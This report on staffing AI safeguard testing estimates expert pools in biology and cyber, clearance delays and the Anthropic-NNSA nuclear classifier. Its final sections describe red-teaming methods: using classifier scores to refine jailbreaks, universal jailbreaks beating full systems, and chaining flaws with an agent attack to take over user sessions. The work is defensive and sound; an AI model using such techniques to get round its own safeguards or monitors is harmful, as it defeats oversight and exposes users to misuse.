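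Anthropic has asked for less experience for at least one post. A job-board copy of its advertisement for a *Biological Safety Research Scientist* lists a requirement of two years or more. The job is to design systems that detect harmful use, which is different work from leading a red team. Anthropic advertised it in April at $300,000 to $320,000 (Anthropic, 2026) and was still advertising it in mid-July.

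An earlier post stayed open for longer. Anthropic advertised for a *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)* (2025) in January 2025 at a salary of $280,000 to $340,000. A later copy gave a minimum of $315,000, and the job board removed it on August 4, 2025, more than six months after the first listing. Anthropic may have struggled to find the right person and raised its offer, or it may have left the advertisement up to hire several people and raised salaries for everyone.

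High pay is weak evidence of a shortage, because these companies also pay their machine-learning engineers very well. The number of teams recruiting is more informative. Anthropic's job posting *Research/Engineer Scientist, CBRN (Bio/Chem)* (2025) was for a safeguards team, and its *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator* (2026) was for the threat intelligence team, which investigates misuse. Including the red team, three teams at the company have looked for people with overlapping backgrounds.

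OODA Loop's *'All it will take is one screw-up'* summarizes a news report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are increasing their biological risk testing and access controls. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, cites an AI safety expert who expects a "Mythos moment" for biology, a sudden jump in ability like the one Anthropic's Mythos model brought to hacking. If that happens, all three companies will want more biologists at the same time.

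The estimate depends heavily on whether the work requires two years of experience or eight. If two years is enough, the share of scientists with enough experience might be 60 percent instead of 30, which would double the middle estimate to about 300. A developer that needs one senior person to lead a red team has far fewer candidates to choose from than a developer that can put several junior scientists under that person.

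### Why the cybersecurity workforce gap is a poor guide

Cybersecurity seems to have better statistics. ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals, has surveyed the workforce for years. Its *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) puts the active global workforce at 5.5 million. ITPro's *Cyber workforce growth slows as budget constraints hit hiring targets* reports a gap of about 4.8 million people from the same study.

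ISC2 calculated the workforce gap by subtracting the number of professionals already working from the number that surveyed security staff said their organizations needed to be properly secure. The gap can therefore include positions that organizations have not advertised and could not afford to fill.

ISC2 dropped the estimate from its latest study, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), explaining that respondents now consider missing skills a bigger problem than missing people. It surveyed a record 16,029 practitioners and decision-makers. They most often said their teams needed skills in AI (41 percent), cloud security (36 percent) and risk assessment (29 percent). A third said their organizations lacked the budget to staff their teams adequately.

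These figures don't measure how many people could judge an advanced exploit. The 5.5 million include people who manage passwords, write policies and watch for alerts. Shortages of cloud security staff and exploit specialists could also get worse independently of each other.

Job postings have the same weakness, and the findings also seem to conflict. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 US cybersecurity postings in the first nine months of 2026, down 26.4 percent from the same months of 2025. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reported that the fall was especially large for leadership jobs such as chief information security officer. Yet SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) describes a study of the G7 countries in which senior-titled roles grew by 65 percent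 and junior ones by 5.9 percent.

The studies' results may differ partly because they covered different countries, periods and job titles. The fall in US postings is still evidence against a general shortage of security workers, and it should make it easier for developers to hire people to run test environments or review routine alerts. It is much weaker evidence about a specialty in which a few hundred people may make a difference.

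### People who can write exploits

A more useful figure comes from the market for zero-day exploits, which take advantage of flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. Governments buy them for espionage and military operations. For *Crash (exploit) and burn*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) interviewed about thirty people who know this market, including company founders, researchers and current or former officials.

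The largest groups in the study show that a headcount can overstate how many people can do the work. HackerOne, a bug bounty company, had about 600,000 users in 2020, and its competitor Bugcrowd had over 200,000 hackers in 2024. But several interviewees thought that only thousands of people worldwide could find a zero-day vulnerability and write an exploit for it. They estimated that the number who could be trained to do it well was in the "low hundreds".

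DeSombre Bernsen attributes these estimates to three anonymous interviewees in a secretive business, but they included a company founder and a former intelligence official, who had practical reasons to know how hard people with these skills are to find. It is unclear how many of the low hundreds already do such work well and how many would need more training first. If "thousands" means 4,000, that is about one for every 1,400 people in ISC2's global workforce.

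Some of the 4,000 live where American and British developers can't easily hire them. DeSombre Bernsen found that China has a much larger domestic supply of talent than the United States. Other top researchers live in countries such as Egypt and Vietnam. A developer can contract with someone in Cairo, but can't sensibly give a pre-release model to someone who works for the Chinese security services. Suppose that developers could work with 40 percent of the 4,000, or 1,600 people.

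Many of those are already busy. Writing an exploit for a widely used product can take six to 18 months of full-time work, so a researcher halfway through one has a good reason not to stop for a two-week model test. The work can also pay well. A former official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher might sell a flaw for $100,000 that a customer later buys for $750,000 to $1 million. Some researchers can't discuss their work, and others prefer finding bugs to testing AI models. If 30 percent are willing and free to take on testing, 480 remain.

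| Step | Share | People who can write an exploit | People who can do it very well | Could be wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, from DeSombre Bernsen's interviews | – | 4,000 | 200 | 2 for the larger group, 1.7 for the smaller |
| Within reach of American and British developers | 40% | 1,600 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Willing and free to help | 30% | 480 | 24 | 2 |

The estimate is 160 to 1,400 people for the larger group and 9 to 65 for the smaller one. It doesn't include a separate step for adversarial experience, because writing exploits already requires it. Training can add people, but companies told DeSombre Bernsen that even graduates need a year or more before they can produce a marketable exploit, which is too slow to help with a release next month.

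Both figures may underestimate how many people can test safeguards, because judging an exploit is easier than writing one. Most vulnerability researchers leave the profession within a decade, often for safer jobs in cybersecurity, and many of them could still tell whether an AI model's exploit was serious. Developers can also check many exploits by running them, as with ExploitBench, so they most need the smaller group for targets that no benchmark covers.

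### Checking the flaws that AI models find

AI models have created another large job for the same people. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to let selected organizations use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software. Its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that finding flaws had become much easier and that the bottleneck was now people's capacity to check, report and fix them.

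According to a running count published by Anthropic (2026), its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by November 2, 2026. Security firms had reviewed 6,376, or 17 percent, and confirmed 6,009 as real. The software's maintainers had fixed 629. Anthropic describes human review as "the rate limiting step".

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that no one has checked yet. The totals also change as staff clean up the data, and Anthropic reduced three of them in November after finding duplicates. But the growth since spring is too large for such corrections to explain. Openwall (2026), a security site, quoted the dashboard as showing that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers as of May 22. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087.

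Six outside firms do most of the checking. They reproduce each problem, decide whether it is real, rate how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic doesn't say how long a review takes. If each takes six hours, the firms have spent about 38,000 expert-hours so far, nearly a third of what 480 exploit specialists could supply in a year at five hours a week each. At the same rate, reviewing the remaining candidates would take another 170,000 hours, or about 100 person-years. That excludes 3,225 flaws that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers.

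Some of this work doesn't require someone who can write a zero-day exploit. For example, a less experienced engineer can often reproduce a crash. Experts may also not need to check so many findings, since 94 percent of those reviewed were real.

One reason is that Claude often overstates how serious a flaw is. By May, outside reviewers or Anthropic staff had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They found that 90.6 percent were real flaws but agreed with the rating for only 62.4 percent. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, used later data to compare Claude's ratings with the maintainers'. Among findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Garrity suspects that instructions written by a specialist would improve Claude's ratings. He works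 for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but Anthropic's own figures show the same tendency.

Skipping the check also moves the work to maintainers. By May, several had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write fixes, and each serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. The pool of red-teamers shrinks directly when security firms are short of time, because a firm that can confirm a flaw in a web server can often test a model's cyber safeguards too. Maintainers' workload has no such direct effect, since many are volunteers and few would otherwise be testing AI safeguards.

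Anthropic's roughly 50 initial partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software within weeks, and people had to check those as well as the flaws from Anthropic's own scans. In June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organizations would join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

The rise in cyberattacks since September 2026 also keeps security staff busy, but it competes less directly with safeguard testing for staff. Cleaning up after a break-in mostly takes incident responders, who investigate what happened and restore systems, and most of them don't write exploits. The overlap is greatest when an attacker uses an unfamiliar flaw and the victim needs someone to work out how it functions. In ISC2's 2025 survey, conducted before the attacks increased, 22 percent of respondents said their teams needed forensics and incident response skills, slightly fewer than the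 year before. CyberSN's count of job postings stops at the end of September, which is too early to show any effect.

### Specialists who have left the government

US government layoffs since 2025 may have made some experts easier to hire. A layoff can leave someone who had no time for outside work looking for a job. This raises the share of experts in the estimates above who are willing and free to help, but not the number of people who understand anthrax or browser exploits.

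Federal job losses would probably add only modestly to the number of people in biology who can do the work. Federal laboratories made up 13 percent of the organizations in the Federal Select Agent Program in 2024. If they were of average size, they had about 1,200 of the people approved by the program. If a fifth of those people lost their jobs, applying the steps for Tier 1 agents, scientific experience and adversarial experience would leave about four. Allowing for specialists outside the program raises that to 11. Government scientists are more likely than academics to have worked on biodefense. If adversarial experience is three times as common among them, the number rises to about 30, assuming that all of them want the work.

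Thirty more people would be very useful to a developer that needs three, but they would increase the middle estimate of 150 by only a fifth, much less than the uncertainty in that estimate. Some of the thirty may also have retired or gone to companies with no interest in AI.

The available cybersecurity figures cover all employers. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 24 percent of respondents said their organizations had laid off cybersecurity staff in the past year, rising to 32 percent in organizations with at least 10,000 people. Among respondents in government, 41 percent reported cuts to cybersecurity budgets. These are shares of survey respondents, so they don't show how many people lost their jobs or whether most of them were managers or analysts.

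Exploit specialists who leave the government can also work for its contractors. DeSombre Bernsen found that many staff at the large contractors that sell cyber tools to the US government used to work for the military or intelligence agencies. Intelligence agencies increasingly buy exploits from private firms because their own supply has shrunk while demand has grown. A specialist who leaves an agency may be doing similar work for the same customer a few months later. AI developers can compete to hire that person, but the layoff alone doesn't free up many hours for safeguard work.

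### The range for each field

For biology, a reasonable range is 50 to 600 people, with a middle estimate of about 150. The estimate depends most on the share of willing pathogen scientists who have adversarial experience. If that share is 4 percent, the middle estimate falls to about 60, and if it is 25 percent, the estimate rises to about 365. A developer that needs only ordinary microbiology for a task, such as checking whether a laboratory procedure would work, can drop the requirement for adversarial experience and draw on roughly ten times as many people.

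For cyber, probably between 160 and 1,400 people are both able to judge a working exploit and available to do so. The middle estimate is 480. These figures depend far more on the level of skill a test requires than on any other assumption. If a test requires the very best exploit writers, the middle estimate falls to 24.

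## Obtaining clearances and using classified knowledge

Requiring a security clearance makes scarce experts harder to find. If a quarter of the roughly 150 available biologists held a current clearance, a developer that required one could choose from fewer than 40 people. Most safeguard work doesn't need classified information (nuclear weapons are the main exception), so it is worth checking whether a project does before anyone applies for a clearance.

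### When the work needs secrets

The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person never worked for the government. It stays secret unless officials release it, whereas information in other fields is classified only if officials decide to classify it. A company that wrote its own realistic test questions about weapon design, or prompted a model until it gave a working answer, might create material that its staff have no right to hold. Courts have never fully settled how far the law applies to privately developed information, and few companies would want to go to court to find out.

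The government can classify biological information it owns or controls, such as an intelligence report on a foreign laboratory, but no law gives it an automatic claim on a professor's ideas about a virus. An expert quoted in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) said that biological data is mostly open because biology is "not warfare first". Drug companies keep much of their data private, but access depends on a contract rather than a security clearance.

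Classified knowledge in biology is mostly about who is trying to make a weapon, how far they have got, and what earlier weapons programs learned. It is most useful for threat modeling and for judging the occasional model answer that might be a real breakthrough. In cyber, intelligence agencies know about undisclosed flaws and about the systems that foreign states are preparing to attack, but private researchers write exploits without any clearance.

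Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, showed how much a team can do with open information. They used no classified material in this study for the research organization RAND, and they did not consider clearances when choosing the researchers. Twelve teams of three each planned a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had a language model. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks, for a total of up to 2,880 hours across all teams. Four biology experts and four security experts then scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9.

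The plans made with a language model were not significantly better than those made without one. The models in the study date from summer 2023, so the result is of little use for judging today's models, but the method would work just as well on a new one. Classified knowledge could fix one weakness in the method. Some participants knew little about how past biological plots had failed, and the scorers couldn't consult secret records of failed weapons programs. The study avoided clearances but still took seven weeks, longer than the 33 days OpenAI had before releasing GPT-6 Astra.

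### Getting someone cleared in the United States

An employer has to sponsor any application for a US security clearance, and the sponsorship rules don't suit the way developers use experts. According to *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, a guide from the job board ClearedJobs.Net, a company must show that the person needs access for work under a classified contract, so it can't clear virologists in case it needs them for a future model. It also can't sponsor a subcontractor's staff or anyone else it doesn't employ. A university scientist who consults for a developer five hours a week would therefore need a different sponsor or a job at the company. The company can start the process before a new employee's first day, but only once that person has accepted a written offer.

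Normally only US citizens can get clearances, though other people can get limited access in rare cases. AI developers recruit worldwide, so some of the engineers who build a safeguard may be unable to join the classified part of the work.

The company also needs its own approval, called a facility clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most US background investigations, checks whether foreign owners could influence the company. DCSA aims to finish 90 percent of these reviews within 14 days of receiving the paperwork, but preparing the paperwork can take much longer. Minutes from NISPPAC (2026), a committee where officials and contractors discuss the handling of government secrets, record a complaint that one question about agreements with foreigners takes months of internal coordination to answer. A developer with foreign investors and customers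 would probably take just as long to answer it.

Most of the wait for a security clearance comes after the investigation. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports that a Top Secret clearance at a defense contractor takes an average of 243 days. Starting the case takes 20 days, investigating the person takes 97, and adjudication, when officials decide whether to grant the clearance, takes 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days on average, 117 of them for adjudication.

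These waits look longer than the 227 and 156 days in ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), but the older figures cover only the fastest 90 percent of cases. DCSA now reports the average of all cases, so comparing the two sets doesn't show how much the wait has changed.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* shows that the time to investigate applicants for the most sensitive jobs, including those with Top Secret access, fell from 157 days to 60 on the old measure. But as investigators finished old cases, much of the queue moved to the adjudicators, who in March 2026 had a backlog of 3,000 cases at the Top Secret level and 9,000 at the Secret level. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that DCSA hopes AI will speed up investigations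 further. Even if AI cut investigation time to zero, an average Top Secret applicant would still wait nearly five months for the other two stages.

Demand is also growing. DCSA's pending investigations rose from about 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by that summer. Government cyber teams face the same delays as everyone else. In September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

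Delay is a bigger concern for planners than refusal, because 98 percent of decisions go in the applicant's favor. The best way to avoid the delay is to hire someone who already has a clearance. Transferring a clearance between employers took about two days within the Department of War in spring 2026, though transfers between departments may be slower. Careful paperwork also helps a little. Another ClearedJobs.Net guide, *What DCSA Actually Does*, reports that DCSA sent back 3.4 percent of applications at the first stage, which delayed each by an average of 12.5 days.

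About 80 percent of people going through vetting can start work after a preliminary check, but that check alone doesn't let them see classified information. Some contractors' employees get an interim clearance that does allow access, though at the Secret level it doesn't cover nuclear weapons information.

Any schedule also needs a margin for error because the official data on vetting times is unreliable. The same guide reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found 86 percent of agencies' figures on these times to be inaccurate, with a third of the data off by more than 20 percent. The GAO also found that the official statistics leave out some time at the start of the process. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* reports that the official wait for a Secret clearance in one quarter changed from 104 days to 92 between two reports, neither of which mentioned the change.

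### The Energy Department's clearances

The Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, has its own clearances for nuclear information. Its Q clearance roughly corresponds to Top Secret and its L clearance to Secret. The department runs this program separately from DCSA's, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Clearance Processing Times Head in the Right Direction* (2022). An expert with a Defense Department clearance may therefore still need a Q clearance before joining the NNSA's work.

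The Energy Department's 2025 charts for contractors, included in the NISPPAC minutes, show waits for Top Secret clearances of 153 days in one month and 187 in another. Waits for Secret clearances ranged from 93 to 110 days in the months with labeled figures. These figures again cover only the fastest 90 percent of cases, so they don't prove that the Energy Department is quicker than the Defense Department.

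### Clearances in Britain

Applicants in Britain also need a sponsor. UK Security Vetting, the government's vetting service, offers Security Check (SC) for regular access to secret material and Developed Vetting (DV) for top secret material. Non-citizens can apply for either, although some jobs are open only to British citizens. Applicants normally need to have lived in Britain for several years, and often ten for DV, which rules out many recent arrivals.

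UK Security Vetting aims to complete 85 percent of Security Check (SC) cases within 25 days and 85 percent of Developed Vetting (DV) cases within 95 days. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* found that in the worst months of 2022 the service met the deadline for only 15 percent of lower-level cases and 7 percent of DV cases. In *Defence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Jarvis (2026) stated that the service was meeting its targets in April 2026, but the government doesn't publish detailed waiting times.

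After vetting, the sponsor's own decision may take as long as the vetting did. ONR's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024), a response from Britain's nuclear regulator, states that the regulator aims to decide within a further 95 days. A developer whose sponsor works similarly should allow about six months in total. When the NAO investigated, departments could request priority for up to 3 percent of their cases, so a developer working with a government institute could ask whether its experts qualify.

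| Clearance | Wait | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Top Secret, defense contractors | 243 days | Average of all cases | ClearanceJobs |
| US Secret, defense contractors | 197 days | Average of all cases | ClearanceJobs |
| US Energy Department, Top Secret level | 153 and 187 days | Fastest 90% in two months of 2025 | NISPPAC |
| US Energy Department, Secret level | 93–110 days | Fastest 90% in several months of 2025 | NISPPAC |
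| UK Developed Vetting | 95 days | Target for 85% of cases, before the sponsor's decision | ONR |
| UK Security Check | 25 days | Target for 85% of cases | NAO |

### Secure rooms and computers

People with clearances can discuss and store the most sensitive material only in rooms the government has approved. Contractors told NISPPAC in March 2026 that approval was taking 12 to 18 months. In their slides, they attributed the delay to a backlog at one approving organization, so a developer that gets approval from a different one may wait less.

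Existing rooms may also need rebuilding. In the meeting's transcript, also published by NISPPAC (2026), an industry representative complained about rules meant to stop electronic signals from leaking out. Companies may have to tear out and replace a wall to comply, and few have spare secure space to use in the meantime. Officials had also considered allowing only US citizens to build such rooms, which could make builders harder to find. Storage areas for less sensitive material became easier to arrange in January 2026, when contractors regained the right to approve some of their own.

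A computer system for classified work needs separate approval, which takes DCSA 64 days on average. An AI developer's system may have to be much larger than a few laptops, since testers need enough hardware to run the model and, ideally, its safeguards.

Some developers can do classified work without building their own secure facilities or computer systems. A US pilot program lets small contractors and universities do secret and top secret work on a service provider's approved systems. An AI company might not qualify for the pilot, but it could try to borrow space and computers from a government laboratory.

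### Which steps can overlap

Suppose a developer already has a facility clearance and wants one more employee to do top secret work in a new room of its own. It can begin the person's clearance and the room's approval on the same day. The computer system normally has to wait for the room, although staff can prepare the documents in advance. The total time is then

$$T = \max(P,\ R + C)$$

where $P$ is the wait for the person's clearance, $R$ is the wait for the room and $C$ is the wait for the computers. With 243 days for the clearance, 12 to 18 months for the room and 64 days for the computers, the developer needs about 14 to 20 months. Doing everything in sequence would take 22 to 28 months.

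Getting the room takes so long that a faster clearance wouldn't help. An employee cleared 100 days early would just wait longer for somewhere to work. With a borrowed room and computers, however, the total falls to the 243 days the clearance takes, and each day cut from the clearance shortens the total by a day.

Money can pay for builders, lawyers and hardware, but it cannot make an adjudicator decide faster. Even the shortest of these schedules for a newly sponsored person is far longer than the interval between assessing a model and releasing it, so classified work needs to be planned separately from individual releases. One sensible arrangement is for cleared experts to check the threat model occasionally, since it should last through several releases, while people without clearances test each release.

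### How Anthropic used secrets it couldn't see

In April 2024, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing whether Claude could help someone develop nuclear weapons. NNSA staff worked with the model on cloud servers approved for top secret material, so they could use classified knowledge without revealing it to Anthropic. They continued red-teaming for a year.

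The NNSA then wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic staff read it, and the company's engineers used it to build a classifier.

Anthropic and the NNSA still had to test whether the classifier worked. The NNSA couldn't reveal all the classified information behind its judgments, and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations. Instead, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated artificial ones, some harmful and some benign, numbering more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked whether each score matched the right label. NNSA experts could mark a label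 as wrong without revealing the classified reason. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful queries and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2 percent. Since all the errors were missed harmful queries, about 73 percent of the test prompts must have been harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign. When a test finds no errors in $n$ cases, the true error rate could still be as high as roughly $3/n$ at the 95 percent confidence level, which is nearly 4 percent for 80 benign prompts.

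When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some users who were only discussing the news. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second step that automatically summarizes several flagged conversations together to provide more context. This step matters because harmful nuclear queries are rare. If users had 100,000 harmless nuclear conversations and ten harmful ones, a classifier with a 1 percent false alarm rate would flag 1,000 harmless conversations along with nine or ten harmful ones.

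In real use, the classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts that Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know about it, sent Claude during routine tests. This is a better check than the artificial prompts because the red-teamers hadn't written theirs to match the NNSA's list. However, Anthropic gives no count, and the red-teamers may have asked fairly obvious questions. Anthropic initially ran the classifier on only part of Claude's traffic, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also reported, so some harmful conversations would never have gone through it.

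Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, questioned the value of the project in a Wired article in October 2025. She argued that if Claude had never been trained on sensitive nuclear information, the NNSA's tests might show only that the model lacked that information, not that the testing was thorough. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work is building safeguards early for risks that future models may pose.

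Khlaaf's objection is strong against any claim that a year of red-teaming proved Claude safe, but weaker against the classifier, which can recognize what a user is trying to do even when the model can't help. However, the artificial prompts came from the NNSA's own examples, so the test mainly showed that the classifier had learned what the agency chose to share. If the NNSA left out a route to a weapon because describing it would reveal too much, the classifier could get a perfect score and still miss prompts about that route.

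### Three ways to use classified knowledge

A developer that needs classified knowledge can get clearances for its own staff, take its model to people who already have them, or ask the government for a version of the knowledge that can be shared. The NNSA project combined the second and third approaches.

Employees with security clearances give the most continuous coverage, because they know how the safeguards work and can advise on one model after another without waiting for a government team. But they can't share the classified information they learn with uncleared colleagues, and a classifier rule based on a secret may itself be secret. They can still advise that a planned test is missing something important, if the government agrees that the advice reveals nothing classified.

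Taking the model to government experts avoids the wait for new clearances and suits questions that require classified knowledge. But the developer has to install each new model in the secure system, and the testers may be unable to explain what they found. They may also be testing a copy without the classifiers and account monitoring that protect the public version, in which case their results show what the model can produce but only partly how well the safeguards work.

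Government laboratories can also contribute ordinary expertise. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory who began testing GPT-4o on standard biology tasks, such as growing and separating cells, in July 2024, after OpenAI had released the model. Tests run after release can help developers plan the next model's safeguards, but they come too late to change the first release.

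The first shareable version of classified knowledge takes the longest to produce. About 16 months passed between the start of the NNSA's testing and Anthropic's announcement of the classifier in August 2025. After that, engineers without clearances could use the list every day. Anthropic planned to offer its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, so a second company might need far less time.

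| Approach | Time | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the company's staff | About 8 months with borrowed facilities, 14–20 with a new room | Continuing advice on every model | Staff can't pass secrets to colleagues who build the safeguards |
| Take the model to cleared experts | A year of red-teaming in the NNSA case, plus any wait for secure computers | Tests that use the full secret knowledge | Needs repeating for new models, and results may stay secret |
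| Get a shareable version | About 16 months in the NNSA case, probably less for the next developer | Everyday use by uncleared staff | Covers only what the government agrees to release |

For nuclear weapons, the third approach is the most practical for everyday safeguards, with government experts occasionally testing whether the list still works. A developer will rarely need to get security clearances for more than a few employees, mainly so they can deal with the government.

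Anthropic suggested that the partnership could be a model for other areas of national security, but there seems to be no public equivalent for biology or cyber. The Los Alamos tests, an example of the second approach, didn't depend on secrets. A biological list would also be harder to write than a nuclear one, because harmful and legitimate questions overlap more in biology. The government might help most by providing a short list of methods that proved important in past weapons programs, but officials could reasonably fear that the list would guide an attacker.

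In cybersecurity, agencies could describe how foreign hacking groups behave, such as the order in which they carry out certain tasks, so that developers could look for the same behavior in account activity. Sharing a list of secret software flaws would be more dangerous, and the list would go out of date as companies fixed them.

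## Booking time with government and independent testers

A developer that can't hire enough experts can ask an outside organization to test its safeguards. Government testers include the UK AISI and the US CAISI. Private ones include SecureBio for biology and Irregular for cyber. Several of these organizations work with competing developers, so a company has to reserve their time, often before it knows when its model will be ready.

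Government testing is voluntary in both countries, but developers can't count on getting it. AISI said in 2024 that it had spent its first year on systems likely to match or surpass the best then available. A company with a less capable model may have to rely on private testers.

### What testers need before they start

The most detailed public accounts of such tests are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both companies gave the government testers far more access than ordinary users have.

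Testers need a version of the model without safeguards. If the protected model gives a vague answer about a virus, a tester can't tell whether the safeguards blocked a fuller answer or the model couldn't have given one. The unprotected version shows what a full answer looks like, so the tester can judge how much of it a jailbreak recovers. Anthropic supplied versions with several levels of protection, so testers could develop an attack on the unprotected version and then adapt it to stronger defenses.

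Testers also benefit from seeing how close an attempt came to succeeding. An ordinary user learns only whether a classifier blocked a message, but Anthropic showed testers the classifier's scores. If a change to a prompt lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6, the tester knows to try similar changes. OpenAI let UK AISI read its monitoring models' reasoning, which serves the same purpose.

Anthropic also gave testers documentation of its safeguards' design and known weaknesses, along with its detailed content rules, which included specific prohibited requests and the criteria for grading answers. Without the rules, a tester could spend two days extracting information that the developer doesn't restrict.

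OpenAI also switched off its system for banning accounts, which would otherwise have kept interrupting the testers. This makes a test harsher than a real attack. OpenAI stresses that ordinary attackers lack the access and expertise that UK AISI had, so some of the failures would be much harder for them to find. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is sound. Planners should ask both what testers can do with full access and whether account monitoring would have caught them along the way.

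The developer's own engineers have to prepare all this. OpenAI built custom configurations for UK AISI and changed them as results came in. Incomplete access can waste part of a booking. According to OpenAI, UK AISI found that up to 80 percent of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. UK AISI had planned to use those summaries to monitor the model during its cyber tests. A developer can avoid some of these problems by having its staff try the tester's account on a long task a few days before the booking starts.

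### From booking to retest

A test normally starts with an agreement on access and secrecy. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that cover tests before and after release, information-sharing and work in classified environments. The NNSA project also required classified work. A developer with a standing agreement can begin its next test without negotiating all the terms again.

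Testers can do some preparation before the final model is ready. CAISSI, then called CAISI, used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. Once the main test begins, the testers report weaknesses as they find them. The developer's engineers reproduce each one, decide how serious it is and fix it, and the testers try again.

SecureBio first got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before the public release. If a developer had 33 days, the most OpenAI could have had for GPT-6 Astra, and gave its tester the same 22, it would have only 11 days to find the tester, sign a contract and set up the accounts.

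Testers can check less in a shorter booking. SecureBio had access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with OpenAI's biology filters turned off. Three of its PhD scientists spent about 22 hours questioning the models by hand, not counting automated tests, analysis and other work. They found that the models usually redirected dangerous questions to safer topics, but that rewording a request could sometimes weaken a refusal. SecureBio did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks and said it was uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards. A week was enough to measure the models' knowledge and take a first look at their refusals, but a developer that needs evidence about universal jailbreaks should book a separate test.

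UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biology safeguards took much longer. It began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, or roughly one a week. Anthropic spoke to its government testers daily at critical times. Such frequent contact suits a test in which each fix can open a new weakness, but it prevents the testers from spending a month with another client between rounds.

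OpenAI didn't tie UK AISI's work to a single launch, and both companies concluded that ongoing testing finds more than a one-off test. However, a tester who stays with one developer all summer is less available to the others.

### What the tests changed

Some of UK AISI's reports led OpenAI to change the product itself. Others led it to correct how it enforced its policies or to retrain parts of its classifiers. UK AISI also found gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out unchecked. A test of the model alone would probably have missed those gaps.

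By the end of the period, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find universal jailbreaks that beat the full system, and its attempts triggered many warnings. OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI didn't publish a separate assessment, but it directed readers to the companies' accounts and agreed that the in-depth access had been necessary.

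CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 focused more on the product's security than on misuse of the model. Its team found two flaws that seemed harmless at first because OpenAI's other protections kept them from being exploited. By combining them with an attack on the AI agent, the team could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The team needed people who understood ordinary software flaws and people who understood AI agents.

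Some fixes take longer. The two institutes tested Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and kept finding weaknesses afterward. Anthropic patched some of them individually, but it had to redesign its safeguard architecture after one universal jailbreak exposed a problem that a patch wouldn't solve. A schedule that allows a day for fixes would be too short for a redesign, and nobody can know in advance which kind of flaw the testers will find.

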